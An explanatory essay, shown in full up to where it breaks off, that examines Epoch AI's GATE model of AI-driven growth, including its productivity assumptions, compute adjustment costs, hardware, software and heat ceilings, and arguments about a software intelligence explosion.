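GATE's growth rate can level off because Epoch holds constant general productivity (A), the economy's efficiency at turning inputs into output. Each dollar of chips and machines therefore adds the same amount to output however rich the world becomes.

Chips and algorithms are an exception, since research improves both. While they improve, each dollar buys more effective labour and the growth rate can keep rising. Epoch AI notes in its documentation that this research could itself produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that output would become infinite in finite time. This would happen if the returns to research stayed above 1, and they start at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software by default. But Epoch sets maximum levels for both technologies, so the gains eventually run out. The plateau therefore depends on these limits as well as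 on constant general productivity. It isn't permanent, because a limit on waste heat eventually caps the world's total computation.

In the technical paper, Epoch gives several reasons for leaving out technological progress outside AI. The AI part of the model already covers technological progress in detail, and holding the rest constant makes the simulation simpler and easier to solve. If AI could raise general productivity, growth would become hyperbolic for many parameter values. Future consumption would then be unbounded, which is hard to handle in a model that maximises a household's utility. Epoch would probably also need to add limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

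These are reasonable grounds for a first version, though the difficulty with unbounded consumption is probably a practical one. A simulation that moves in one-year steps can't track a quantity that becomes infinite between two of them. Infinite consumption wouldn't make the planner's total utility infinite, because with η at 1.45, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption rises.

Epoch acknowledges that this choice excludes AI's contribution to research in general, one of the effects that most interests economists, and may make the growth estimates too conservative. In the paper's conclusion, Epoch notes that models based only on accumulating inputs often predict a plateau after full automation, and proposes adding general research to test whether that prediction is robust. The plateau therefore largely results from this omission and is little evidence of whether real growth would level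 off.

### What it would take for growth to keep accelerating

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out the conditions under which AI could cause a singularity. They distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

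A fully automated economy needs only steady progress in general productivity to have a Type I explosion. If productivity A rises at a rate g, the growth rate of output in their model is:

growth = g + s × A − δ

Here δ is the depreciation rate. The growth rate keeps rising because A does. In the worked example above, every 1% improvement in general productivity would permanently add 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to the growth rate (measured in logs), whether the improvement came from AI or from human engineers designing better turbines. Ordinary technological progress would therefore be enough to keep the growth rate rising, instead of levelling off as it does in GATE.

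A Type II explosion can happen if AI also automates research. In the simplest version, productivity improves itself:

dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

If φ is above zero, productivity's growth rate rises with its level. Suppose φ is 0.5 and productivity starts out growing at 2% a year. It quadruples in 50 years, by which time it is growing at 4% a year. The next quadrupling takes 25 years and the one after that takes 12.5. Each takes half as long as the one before, so any number of them fit within the first 100 years.

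Full automation isn't always necessary. If automated and human tasks can replace one another more easily than they can in GATE, Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion occurs whenever γ is greater than 1:

γ = σ / (1 − p) × q / (1 − φ)

In this formula, p is the automated share of goods production and q the automated share of research. The parameter σ measures how strongly new ideas raise output, and φ now measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. If p, q and φ are all one half, any σ above one half is enough. In GATE, where tasks are strong complements, the remaining human tasks would prevent this.

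But the formula also suggests that growth in GATE would become hyperbolic after full automation if Epoch let A respond to research. As p approaches 1, γ grows without limit as long as computers or machines do some of the research. Even if ideas were getting much harder to find, a rapidly growing economy could devote ever more resources to finding them. This helps explain why Epoch expected hyperbolic growth for many parameter values.

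Aghion and colleagues also discuss several objections to singularities. One is that ideas may become so hard to find that progress slows even when AI does all the research. Aghion and colleagues show that this prevents an explosion in their simplest model, where φ would be zero or negative, though by the argument above it would be a weaker obstacle if AI had also automated the production of goods. Another is that competition could discourage innovation. If AI made each new product obsolete almost immediately, people would have little reason to do whatever research still required them.

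Their most persuasive objection is that some essential processes may not improve much, however intelligent the researchers. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power plants. When tasks are complements, productivity eventually depends on the ones that can't improve. The economy might then return to AK growth, provided machines can do those tasks cheaply. If so, GATE's plateau would be roughly right for the very long run, although growth could be much faster before the plateau.

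### Land and other fixed inputs

The assumption of constant returns also fails if an important input, such as land or resources, is in fixed supply. Users can test this by setting μ above zero, up to a maximum of 0.3. Epoch explains the default of zero only as a way to leave the fixed factor out, so the default is a simplification rather than an estimate of how much land and resources matter.

Doubling both effective labour and capital raises output by 87% when μ is 0.1 and by 62% when μ is 0.3, instead of 100%. The return on investment falls as the economy expands, and the planner stops expanding it once the return has fallen to about 5%.

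How soon growth ends depends strongly on μ. With computation at 2025 prices and the other assumptions of the worked example, output could rise to between 25,000 and 110,000 times its starting level if μ is 0.1, but only about four to six times if μ is 0.3. Each tenfold fall in the cost of effective compute would raise the limit for μ = 0.3 by a factor of about 15. Better technology could therefore postpone the end of growth for a long time, but not forever, because chips and algorithms in GATE have maximum efficiencies.

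General productivity would make a large difference here too. When everything except a fixed factor can be accumulated, long-run growth is approximately:

growth = (growth of A) / μ

Productivity growth of 1% a year would sustain output growth of about 10% a year if μ is 0.1, and about 3.3% if μ is 0.3. A fixed factor slows output growth and rising productivity speeds it up, but the default run omits both. Epoch can't assume that the errors cancel out, because the net effect depends on μ and the rate of productivity growth, and nobody knows either for an automated economy.

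### If some tasks stay human

If AI could never do some tasks, growth would eventually fall to that of the human workforce, but the economy might look fully automated for decades before then. If AI could do 99% of tasks, workers moved freely and capital kept pace, the natural log of output could rise by 0.5 a year for about 23 years before output reached its ceiling of 119,000 times the starting level. At 90% automation, the ceiling would be 345 times the starting level, and output could grow at that rate for about 12 years. These durations are upper limits, because growth would slow before output reached the ceiling and some of the increase would happen before automation stopped.

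The share of tasks done by people might also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows at a steady exponential rate. In their example the rate is only about 2% a year, and labour still earns about two-thirds of income in the long run, because the few tasks left to people remain essential and scarce.

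With GATE's default ρ, the same pattern could produce much faster growth. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the upper limit on effective labour would rise by 31% a year. Output could grow at the same rate if digital workers were plentiful and capital grew as fast. Explosive growth could therefore last a long time without full automation, but only if automation continued.

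### Whether labour is what accumulates

Epoch describes the whole process as "labor accumulation". In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub called this his only real disagreement with the paper. He argued that the world accumulates ideas, such as better algorithms, and specialised capital, such as the chips that run them. It doesn't accumulate instances of a language model solving a problem, because users can switch those on and off as needed. He thought most macroeconomists would find it more natural to describe AI in terms of ideas and capital. He also said the paper had left him without a simple explanation of labour accumulation that he could give a colleague.

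Epoch replies in a footnote that the term is a metaphor. It agrees that the underlying process is the accumulation of compute, which resembles ordinary capital accumulation, but finds the metaphor simpler than adding more inputs and letting the ease of substituting one for another change over time. It also wants to emphasise that AI after full automation could replace people in all tasks, unlike earlier machines such as tractors, which replace people in some tasks and make them more productive in others.

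Treating the digital workforce as compute, as Golub does, rather than as labour gives the same output in the production function, because a workforce of a given size needs a given amount of effective compute. Golub's description does make the costs easier to see. Digital workers last only as long as their chips, and in the worked example, replacing the chips that fail takes 17% to 20% of world output.

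"Labor accumulation" covers both capital and ideas, which affect growth differently. A chip can do only one job at a time, so doubling the digital workforce with existing technology means doubling the number of chips, but a better algorithm can run on every chip at once. Accumulating capital alone therefore leads to AK growth, in which output grows at a constant rate, while new ideas can make growth accelerate until they run out. Using one term for both makes it harder to see that GATE's growth rate settles only if hardware and software progress are limited.

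## How fast compute accumulates, and where it stops

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the planner could buy any number of chips at a constant price. In GATE, the price rises steeply with the speed of expansion, so the world's stock of chips can grow quickly but can't jump. The model also limits how good chips and algorithms can become and how much computation the planet can support.

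### From chips to effective compute

The physical computation that the world's chips can perform in a year, Q, changes as follows:

dQ/dt = I × H − 0.3 × Q

H is hardware efficiency, the computation per year that a dollar of new chips provides. I is what the new chips would cost if there were no adjustment costs. The last term is depreciation of 30% a year.

Effective compute, C, is Q multiplied by the algorithm factor, S:

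dC/dt = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

Software progress multiplies the whole stock, C, while hardware efficiency affects only new purchases, so a better chip design takes effect gradually. Suppose a new design were twice as good and the planner replaced worn-out chips at a constant rate and price. The stock would eventually double, but getting halfway there would take more than two years, the time it takes half of the old chips to fail.

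Epoch AI based the 30% on a study of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average. That implies a failure rate of 36%, which Epoch rounded down. Titan may be a poor guide to current chips, because some of its processors failed unusually early and the replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. In its data on AI chip sales, Epoch AI notes that the lifetime of AI hardware is controversial and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If chips last longer than GATE assumes, a large digital workforce would cost less to maintain.

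### How quickly chips improve

The planner can raise H by paying for hardware research:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−0.0769) × R^0.14 × Λ

R is yearly research spending, which starts at $100 billion, and θ is a constant that sets the starting growth rate at 27.5% a year, a doubling about every two and a half years. The exponent on R is small, so ten times as much spending speeds up progress by only 38%. The exponent on H is negative, so improvements get harder to find as chips get better. Progress also slows as Λ falls, where Λ is the share of the distance to the hardware ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. The default ceiling is five orders of magnitude above the starting level, so the fall in Λ removes a fifth of the original pace with every tenfold improvement.

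Because these effects compound, once chips have improved a thousandfold, research spending would have to be about 30,000 times its starting level to keep them improving at 27.5% a year.

Epoch's two descriptions of this equation give different returns to hardware research, defined as the research exponent divided by the size of the exponent on H. The documentation gives 5.2, while the exponents in the technical paper, *GATE*, give 1.8. Epoch apparently calculated the exponent on H from a research exponent of 0.4, then cut the research exponent to 0.14 to allow for rising research costs but left the exponent on H unchanged. Both 5.2 and 1.8 are above 1, so without a ceiling, hardware efficiency would eventually grow faster than the spending on it.

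Recent hardware has improved at roughly the starting pace. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year. By the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 systems provided 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as its older H100 and H200 chips.

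### Why the stock cannot jump

Adjustment costs depend on how much computing power the planner adds in a year compared with what already exists. If x is that ratio, Epoch's formula makes the average price of new chips this multiple of the price without adjustment costs:

price multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The timescale a is two years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. When additions equal the existing stock, x is 1 and the multiple is (3^4 − 1) / 8, or 10. The multiple for ordinary capital rises much more slowly, as 1 + x/2 with the default one-year timescale.

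| Added in one year, as a multiple of the existing stock | Price multiple for chips | Price multiple for ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2,431 | 6 |

The additions are gross, so they include replacements for worn-out chips. Just keeping the stock constant requires x = 0.3, which more than doubles the price of every chip.

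Adding chips equal to the existing stock over two years would cost 3.75 times the normal price, and doing it in one year would cost 10 times. If the formula applied to a single month, the cost would be about 4,000 times the normal price. The cost rises without limit as the time shrinks to zero, so no amount of money could increase the stock instantly.

GATE's starting values show how this restrains the planner. The chips available for running AI can perform about 10^28 FLOP a year and would cost $10 billion at the model's price. If the planner spent $200 billion on chips in the first year, roughly what AI firms spent in 2024, it could add 1.3 times the existing stock, which would about double the stock after depreciation. In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output. If the planner spent 10% in the first year, or $11 trillion, it would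 spend 55 times as much but add only 3.4 times as many chips, or 4.3 times the existing stock.

Better chips don't avoid the problem, because x measures computing power, not the number of chips. With the $200 billion budget, doubling hardware efficiency would increase the computing power added by only 26%. This seems too harsh, because a factory that switches to a better design may need new equipment but doesn't need to expand as much as one that makes twice as many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because many were a more powerful type. GATE would treat both sources of growth as equally difficult.

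### The evidence behind the adjustment costs

The two-year timescale comes from John VerWey's 2021 study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. On average, the factories began production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction started, depending on the region. Epoch AI concluded that the industry could expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs.

Less evidence supports the exponent. Economists often assume that adjustment costs for ordinary capital rise with the square of investment. Epoch judged that chips should be considerably harder to scale because they depend on specialised materials and lithography machines, so it chose an exponent of 4, with a range of 3 to 5. Because the timescale could also be anywhere from one to four years, the price of rapid expansion is very uncertain. An addition that doubles the stock could cost between 2.3 and 156 times the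 normal price, and an addition of ten times the stock could cost between 44 and 580,000 times the normal price.

Epoch's documentation also contains an error about what these costs mean. It gives the example of investing an amount equal to the whole existing stock in one year, with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, and puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70%. Epoch's formula gives a different answer. If k is the capital that the investment actually adds, as a share of the stock, then:

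k + k²/2 = 1

The solution is k = 0.73, so the loss is about 27%. Epoch probably reported the share that survives as the share that is lost. The error appears in the explanations for both chips and ordinary capital, but it doesn't affect the equations. With the default settings for chips, which are much steeper than those in the example, the loss would be 63%.

### What adjustment costs do to growth

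Adding these costs to the worked example greatly changes its results. Without them, a fully automated economy with 2025 chips and algorithms grew by 55% to 74% a year. With them, it would grow by only 10% to 13%. (This calculation uses Epoch's equations and defaults, not its simulation. The planner invests until the last dollar spent on chips and the last dollar spent on machines earn the same return, allowing for the fact that a larger stock makes later additions cheaper.)

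Full automation alone would therefore not produce explosive growth at 2025 levels of technology. Explosive growth would return, at 30% a year, if effective compute became three to four times cheaper, which would take less than two years at the model's starting rates of progress in hardware and software. With effective compute ten times cheaper, growth would be 55% to 64% a year. With the same improvement, the economy grew 13-fold to 22-fold a year when the planner could expand without friction.

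Adjustment costs don't prevent explosive growth in GATE, but they keep it within a range that a reader might take seriously. The weak evidence for the exponent is therefore a problem, because the speed of growth that the interactive model shows after full automation depends largely on Epoch's judgement about how hard it is to expand a chip industry faster than anyone has tried.

### How fast the world's compute is growing

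The real stock of AI compute has recently grown faster than GATE's adjustment costs would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that it roughly tripled in 2025, when the world installed 2.7 times as much new capacity as in 2024. By January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips.

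Sales of new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Some signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold, so counting arithmetic operations alone understates the growth in useful work the chips can do.

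To triple the stock of compute in one of GATE's yearly steps, the planner would have to add 2.3 times the existing amount, which would make chips 53 times as expensive as normal. If the expansion were spread smoothly over the year, they would be about 18 times as expensive. No such price increase occurred in 2025, when sales almost tripled and performance per dollar continued to improve.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Epoch based its normal price on what buyers were paying for H100s during a shortage, which probably already includes a premium for rapid growth. Scarcity may also lead to longer waits, which the price doesn't reflect. Even so, the formula seems too steep for an industry that has had several years to prepare. In GATE, adjustment costs depend only on this year's additions and the current stock, so a chip industry that has tripled its output every year and has already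 ordered the machines to do so again faces the same multiple as one that has never grown.

If costs were lower than Epoch assumes, growth after full automation would be faster. But a few years of rapid growth from a small base are weak evidence about whether the industry could keep growing that fast once chips absorbed a large share of world output.

By Epoch's defaults, matching the effective labour of all 3.6 billion human workers would take about 550 million H100s, provided AI could do every task with the minimum computation. At the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would reach that level in under four years from 15 million in January 2026. In GATE, the shortage of chips is therefore a less persistent obstacle than the training needed to make AI capable of every task.

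### Three ceilings

GATE has separate limits on the quality of chips, the quality of algorithms and the total amount of physical computation.

| | Starting level | Default ceiling | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency (FLOP a year per dollar) | 10^18 | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
| Algorithm factor | 1 | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Physical computation (FLOP a year) | about 10^28 | 2 × 10^38 | 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 |

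Epoch AI based its hardware ceiling on an estimate that chips made with current technology could eventually perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. It assumed that electricity would become ten times cheaper, at one cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10^24 FLOP per dollar, or 10^23 a year over a ten-year lifetime. This upper bound treats energy as the only cost and ignores other bottlenecks.

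The starting level and the ceiling aren't fully comparable. The efficiency estimate behind the ceiling is for 4-bit calculations, while the H100 figure behind the starting level is for 16-bit calculations, which are more precise and need more energy. By Epoch's conversion, the limit for 16-bit calculations would be about 16 times lower. The 4-bit figure may be more relevant because developers increasingly use less precise numbers, but using it means that part of the supposed hardware improvement comes from easier arithmetic. The ten-year lifetime also conflicts with depreciation of 30% a year, which implies that chips last little more than three years on average.

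The ceiling on total computation comes from heat, since almost all the energy that chips use turns into heat and too much of it would warm the planet. Epoch allowed computing to use about 5 × 10^22 joules a year, which is 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates, and multiplied this by the same efficiency estimate. At the low end of the range, chips are about 30 times less efficient and computing uses only as much energy as the whole world uses today. At the high end, computing uses as much energy as the Earth radiates, which seems unrealistic because it would drastically affect the climate.

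The heat limit takes effect gradually:

usable computation = Q / (1 + Q / (2 × 10^38))

When the nominal stock reaches 2 × 10^38, only half of it is usable. Raising usable compute to 90% of the limit would require nine times that many chips.

The software ceiling is the most speculative, and Epoch considered three arguments about it. The first uses a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about how many parameters a neural network needs to fit its data smoothly. Applied to a standard image-recognition test, the theorem suggested that training could use about 10^10 times less computation than one leading system did. The second compares the estimated 10^36 FLOP needed to train human-level AI with the roughly 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which leaves room for a 10^12-fold improvement. The third is that algorithms had improved by about four orders of magnitude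 since 2014, and Epoch thought another four were more likely than not.

Epoch chose the last and lowest figure. That choice may be less cautious than it looks, because the first argument appears to contain a mistake. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the number of examples a network has to fit, but Epoch used the number of image categories, 1,000. With the roughly 1.3 million images in the training set, the same calculation gives an improvement of 10^4 to 10^5, close to the default. The comparison with the brain still suggests a much higher ceiling. Epoch also gives two different ranges, 50 to 10^8 in the technical paper, as in the table, and 100 to 10^12 in the documentation.

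### How long growth could continue

The ceilings on algorithms and total computation together limit the size of the digital workforce. Their product is 2 × 10^42 eFLOP a year. One unit of effective labour takes about 4.8 × 10^21 eFLOP a year when AI does every task with the minimum computation (see the previous section). The ceilings therefore allow about 4 × 10^20 units, or roughly 10^11 times the human workforce.

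Even this enormous expansion would end fairly soon. If capital kept pace, growth of 30% a year would reach the ceilings in about a century, and growth of 60% in about 54 years. Uncertainty about the ceilings affects the timing less than one might expect, because exponential growth covers orders of magnitude quickly. With the lowest ceilings in the technical paper, effective labour could grow only 250,000-fold, which would take 47 years at 30% a year. With the highest, it could grow about 3 × 10^18-fold, which would take 162 years at the same rate.

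GATE's growth could also be much faster than 60%. If effective compute were a hundred times cheaper than in 2025, the worked example's economy would roughly triple every year despite adjustment costs, and would exhaust the default room in about 23 years. The hardware ceiling determines how affordable the final increase in compute is. Chips that could perform 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year would cost nearly two million times the world's annual output at 2025 prices, but at the hardware ceiling they would cost 18 times 2025 output, before adjustment costs. An economy that had already grown a thousandfold could easily pay for them.

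Steady growth after full automation would last perhaps a few decades in GATE. Once all three ceilings are reached, more chips add almost no usable computation and further investment in machines has diminishing returns, so growth would fall nearly to zero. The human workforce would still grow, but by then people would supply so little of the effective labour that their numbers would hardly affect output.

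The expansion would probably run into other limits before the heat limit, which applies only to chips. Effective labour can't usefully grow 10^11-fold unless buildings and machines multiply on a similar scale, and these also use energy. According to the figures behind the heat limit, computing could use about 100 times as much energy as the world uses now. If the rest of the economy were held to the same limit, it would have to use about a billion times less energy per dollar of output to grow 10^11-fold. If energy use per dollar stayed the same, growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in about 18 years. Epoch's default also leaves out land and raw materials, so the 10^11 figure is the point where GATE's equations stop rather than a plausible size for the real economy.

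### Energy, factories and data movement

The technical paper, *GATE*, says the model's adjustment costs also don't fully capture the nearer limits of electricity supply, advanced chipmaking and infrastructure. It proposes adding these constraints because they could substantially affect how soon and how widely AI is used.

The 550 million H100s in the earlier calculation would draw nearly 400 gigawatts, since each uses up to 700 watts. That is only about 2% of the energy the world now uses, but supplying it as electricity to data centres would require new power stations and transmission lines. GATE has no separate stock of power plants, so a shortage of electricity can't delay the planner. More efficient chips would reduce the demand for electricity, although a planner that doubled the number of chips every year would quickly offset the reduction.

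A new chip factory takes around two years to build, yet GATE lets the planner multiply the stock of factories tenfold within a year if it pays enough. Real buyers can outbid one another for the chips that existing factories produce, but paying more doesn't get them chips from a factory that hasn't been built. A model with construction delays would put a hard limit on short-run growth and might make expansion cheaper when it is planned years ahead. Growth would then probably be slower at the start of a boom and faster later.

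Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that compute could keep growing on its existing trend until 2030, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. In 2026, Epoch AI predicted that a compute crunch was likely near if trends continued, especially for AI agents that process long documents and histories. It expected prices for the most capable systems to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Growth of 2.6-fold a year may therefore be close to the most that suppliers can manage.

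Moving data between chips could constrain training in particular. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that this becomes a severe problem between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. In GATE's default run, AI first becomes able to do every task when the training total reaches 10^34 eFLOP. That would be about 10^31 physical FLOP, the top of the range, if algorithms were a thousand times better than in 2025, and 10^32, above the range, if they were only a hundred times better. However, GATE adds up all the world's training over many years, while the constraint applies to a single run of limited length, so developers might avoid some of the difficulty by training for longer. They might also find methods that need less communication between chips.

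This limit would mostly affect when full automation arrives, because after that GATE's planner stops training new systems, and the digital workers that drive growth can run separately on many small groups of chips. Electricity and chipmaking would constrain growth before and after full automation, since every additional digital worker needs a chip and the power to run it.

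## Why software progress cannot run far ahead of the economy

Adjustment costs slow the growth of GATE's chip stock, but they don't apply to algorithms. A hundredfold improvement in software would give the world a hundred times as many digital workers without any new factories. If AI already did every task and the capital stock stayed fixed, output would rise about 20-fold, because 100^0.65 is about 20. This jump doesn't happen in GATE because Epoch makes software progress respond very weakly to research spending and gives AI no direct part in the research.

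### The research equation

The algorithm factor, S, follows the same kind of equation as hardware efficiency:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

R is the amount the world spends on software research each year. It starts at $5 billion, which Epoch AI calculated by assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. The constant θ makes the starting growth rate 70% a year. Epoch AI chose that figure to represent a doubling every 16 months, the slow end of the published estimates, because progress towards automating all work is probably slower than progress on narrow tests. (The equation treats 70% as a continuous rate, at which S doubles in a year, so software starts out improving somewhat faster than Epoch AI intended.)

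The exponent λ is 0.14, the product of two estimates. The first, 0.4, describes how progress responds to the number of researchers. It comes from a 2024 study of Stockfish by Erdil and colleagues. Stockfish is a chess program with unusually good records of who worked on it and how much it improved. Researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so ten times as many speed up progress only 2.5-fold. The second estimate, 0.35, accounts for price effects. If developers compete for the same scarce experts, much of any extra spending goes on higher pay, and ten times as much money buys only 2.2 times as much research labour. With both effects, a tenfold increase in spending speeds up progress by only 38%, as it does for hardware.

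As with hardware, S^(−φ) represents ideas getting harder to find, and Λ represents the slowdown near the ceiling. With the software ceiling at 10,000, this slowdown reduces the pace of progress by a quarter of its original value for every tenfold improvement.

The equation doesn't include AI researchers. The technical paper, *GATE*, explains that using money as the only input avoids having to track human and AI labour separately, and that total investment becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over more of the research. But θ never changes, so a dollar buys the same amount of research however capable or cheap AI becomes. AI that could do a researcher's job for a dollar a day would speed up research only by making the world richer and so giving the planner more to spend.

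### Two values for the returns to research

Without the ceiling, software's long-run growth rate would equal the growth rate of research spending multiplied by the returns to research (λ/φ).

When better software leads to more research, returns of 1 are the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. If each doubling of S also doubles the research input, the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^(λ − φ) per doubling. Returns above 1 mean that λ is larger than φ, so each improvement makes the next one come faster. If returns are below 1, progress slows down because ideas get harder to find faster than the added research input can offset.

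Epoch's documentation for GATE lists software returns of 1.25, while the paper's defaults of 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ imply returns of 0.44, on the other side of this line. As with hardware, the figures differ because Epoch cut λ from 0.4 to 0.14 without adjusting φ. The 1.25 therefore measures returns to growth in the number of researchers, and the 0.44 returns to growth in their budget.

Neither document gives the value of φ that the interactive model uses. The documentation lists the returns as a setting but doesn't list φ, so the program may calculate φ as 0.14 / 1.25, which is about 0.11. A table in the paper gives the default for λ as 0.0625, which is outside the range of 0.14 to 1 printed beside it. Epoch probably swapped 0.0625 and 0.14, because it used 0.14 to calculate θ.

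Estimates of software returns fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil and colleagues found values between 0.5 and 3 in various fields, and Tom Davidson's 2023 estimates ranged from 0.8 to 5.

### What a hundredfold gain would cost

In a software intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves itself through better algorithms, without much new hardware or economic growth. Some AI researchers have criticised GATE as too conservative because it doesn't allow for one. In a footnote, Potlogea and Ho agree that it doesn't. They say software could technically improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

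They don't show the calculation, but the equation makes it easy to see why. (The figures that follow are simple arithmetic, not results of Epoch's simulation.) A hundredfold gain in one year requires a growth rate of 4.6 in logs, which is 6.6 times the starting rate. Because λ is 0.14, spending would have to rise by a factor of:

6.6^(1/0.14) ≈ 700,000

That comes to about $3.5 quadrillion, or roughly 30 times world output. This is a minimum, because it leaves out that ideas get harder to find and that progress slows near the ceiling. Including both raises the cost to about 2,800 times world output if φ is 0.11, and more than 200,000 times if φ is 0.32.

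The table shows how long the same gain would take at different levels of spending, including both effects.

| Yearly spending on software research | Years to a hundredfold gain if φ is 0.11 | Years if φ is 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 12 | 23 |
| $50 billion | 9 | 16 |
| $500 billion | 6 | 12 |
| $5 trillion | 5 | 9 |
| $110 trillion (all of world output) | 3 | 6 |

Software in GATE therefore improves quickly even when the planner spends little on it, but extra spending speeds it up only slightly. An economy that grew enormously in a year could afford faster research, and after full automation the better algorithms would in turn make the economy grow enormously. But in the model, AI cannot improve a hundredfold in a laboratory while the rest of the economy stays much the same.

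The starting pace makes little difference to this result. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months at the start, the fast end of Epoch's range, the minimum cost would still be nearly twice world output. λ matters much more. Epoch allows values up to 1, at which doubling spending would double progress. With λ at 1 and returns of 1.25, a hundredfold gain in one year would cost about $570 billion, or half a percent of world output, even with both effects included. Potlogea and Ho's conclusion holds for the default settings but not for every setting Epoch considers possible.

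### The case for a software intelligence explosion

People who take a software intelligence explosion seriously object to using money as the input. Once AI can do the research, the supply of researchers depends on how many copies the existing chips can run, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Salaries no longer rise with demand, so there is no obvious reason to include Epoch's 0.35 for price effects. Without it, the exponent is 0.4.

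This greatly changes the hundredfold example. With λ at 0.4, φ at 0.32 and the default ceiling, a hundredfold gain in one year would need about 2,400 times as much research labour as at the start, or 120 million digital researchers. If each needed 10^24 eFLOP a year, which is GATE's minimum for the hardest task, together they would use about 10^32 eFLOP a year. When training reaches the 10^34 eFLOP needed for full automation, the world's yearly effective compute must also be roughly 10^34 eFLOP, so the researchers would use only about 1% of it.

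Fewer digital researchers would be enough if their numbers grew as the algorithms improved. On a fixed stock of chips, an initial 50 million would achieve the same gain in less than six months, and an initial 5 million would take 14 months. These examples start from 2025 algorithms, but software would already have improved a great deal by the time AI could do every task. If it had improved a hundredfold, GATE's ceiling would allow at most another hundredfold improvement, and progress would slow sharply as software approached that ceiling. Each digital researcher might also need much more compute at first because of extra inference.

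The burst of software progress would be fast mainly because automation had suddenly supplied so many researchers, and it wouldn't necessarily accelerate. With these exponents and no ceiling, growth would become 20% faster with every tenfold improvement in software, but GATE's ceiling slows it by a quarter over the same improvement. Progress would therefore slow from the beginning unless the returns to research were above about 1.4.

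In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether the feedback loop of AI improving itself is strong enough for progress to accelerate with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also developed the takeoff model from which Epoch took GATE's FLOP gap. He divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. GATE's equation includes a version of the last step but omits the first, because AI in the model supplies labour to the economy but none directly to AI research.

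The main objection to the middle step is that researchers test ideas by training AI systems, which takes compute. A laboratory with a million digital researchers but no additional chips might therefore spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. In the most extreme version of this objection, extra researchers hardly help unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds a moderate version more plausible, in which scarce compute limits progress to several times today's pace.

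Suppose the research equation is extended so that research effort equals labour to the power a, multiplied by experimental compute to the power 1 − a. If compute is fixed and labour grows in proportion to S, progress accelerates only if 0.4 × a is greater than φ. When φ is 0.32, a must be above 0.8, which makes the exponent on labour more than four times the exponent on compute. Even a modest dependence on experiments would therefore stop the acceleration.

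Better algorithms could weaken the objection by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If testing an idea takes only a tenth as much computation, the same chips can run ten times as many tests, so experimental compute is no longer really fixed. But Davidson points out that some algorithms may show their value only at larger scales of training. A laboratory that couldn't expand its training runs might never discover them, however many small experiments it ran.

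Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats the problem more generally. In Wu's models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the strengths of all the links in a feedback loop. A link's strength is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the one before. One weak link can therefore cancel out several strong ones. If the product were 0.5, for example, an outside improvement of 1% would lead to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, adding up to about 2% in total as the effect faded. Wu's rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but are getting stronger.

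Wu also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at the tests AI developers use without improving as much at other work. GATE can't represent this, because a gain in effective compute always moves AI further along the same sequence of tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Wu's calculation appeared in September 2026. Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evidence was about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

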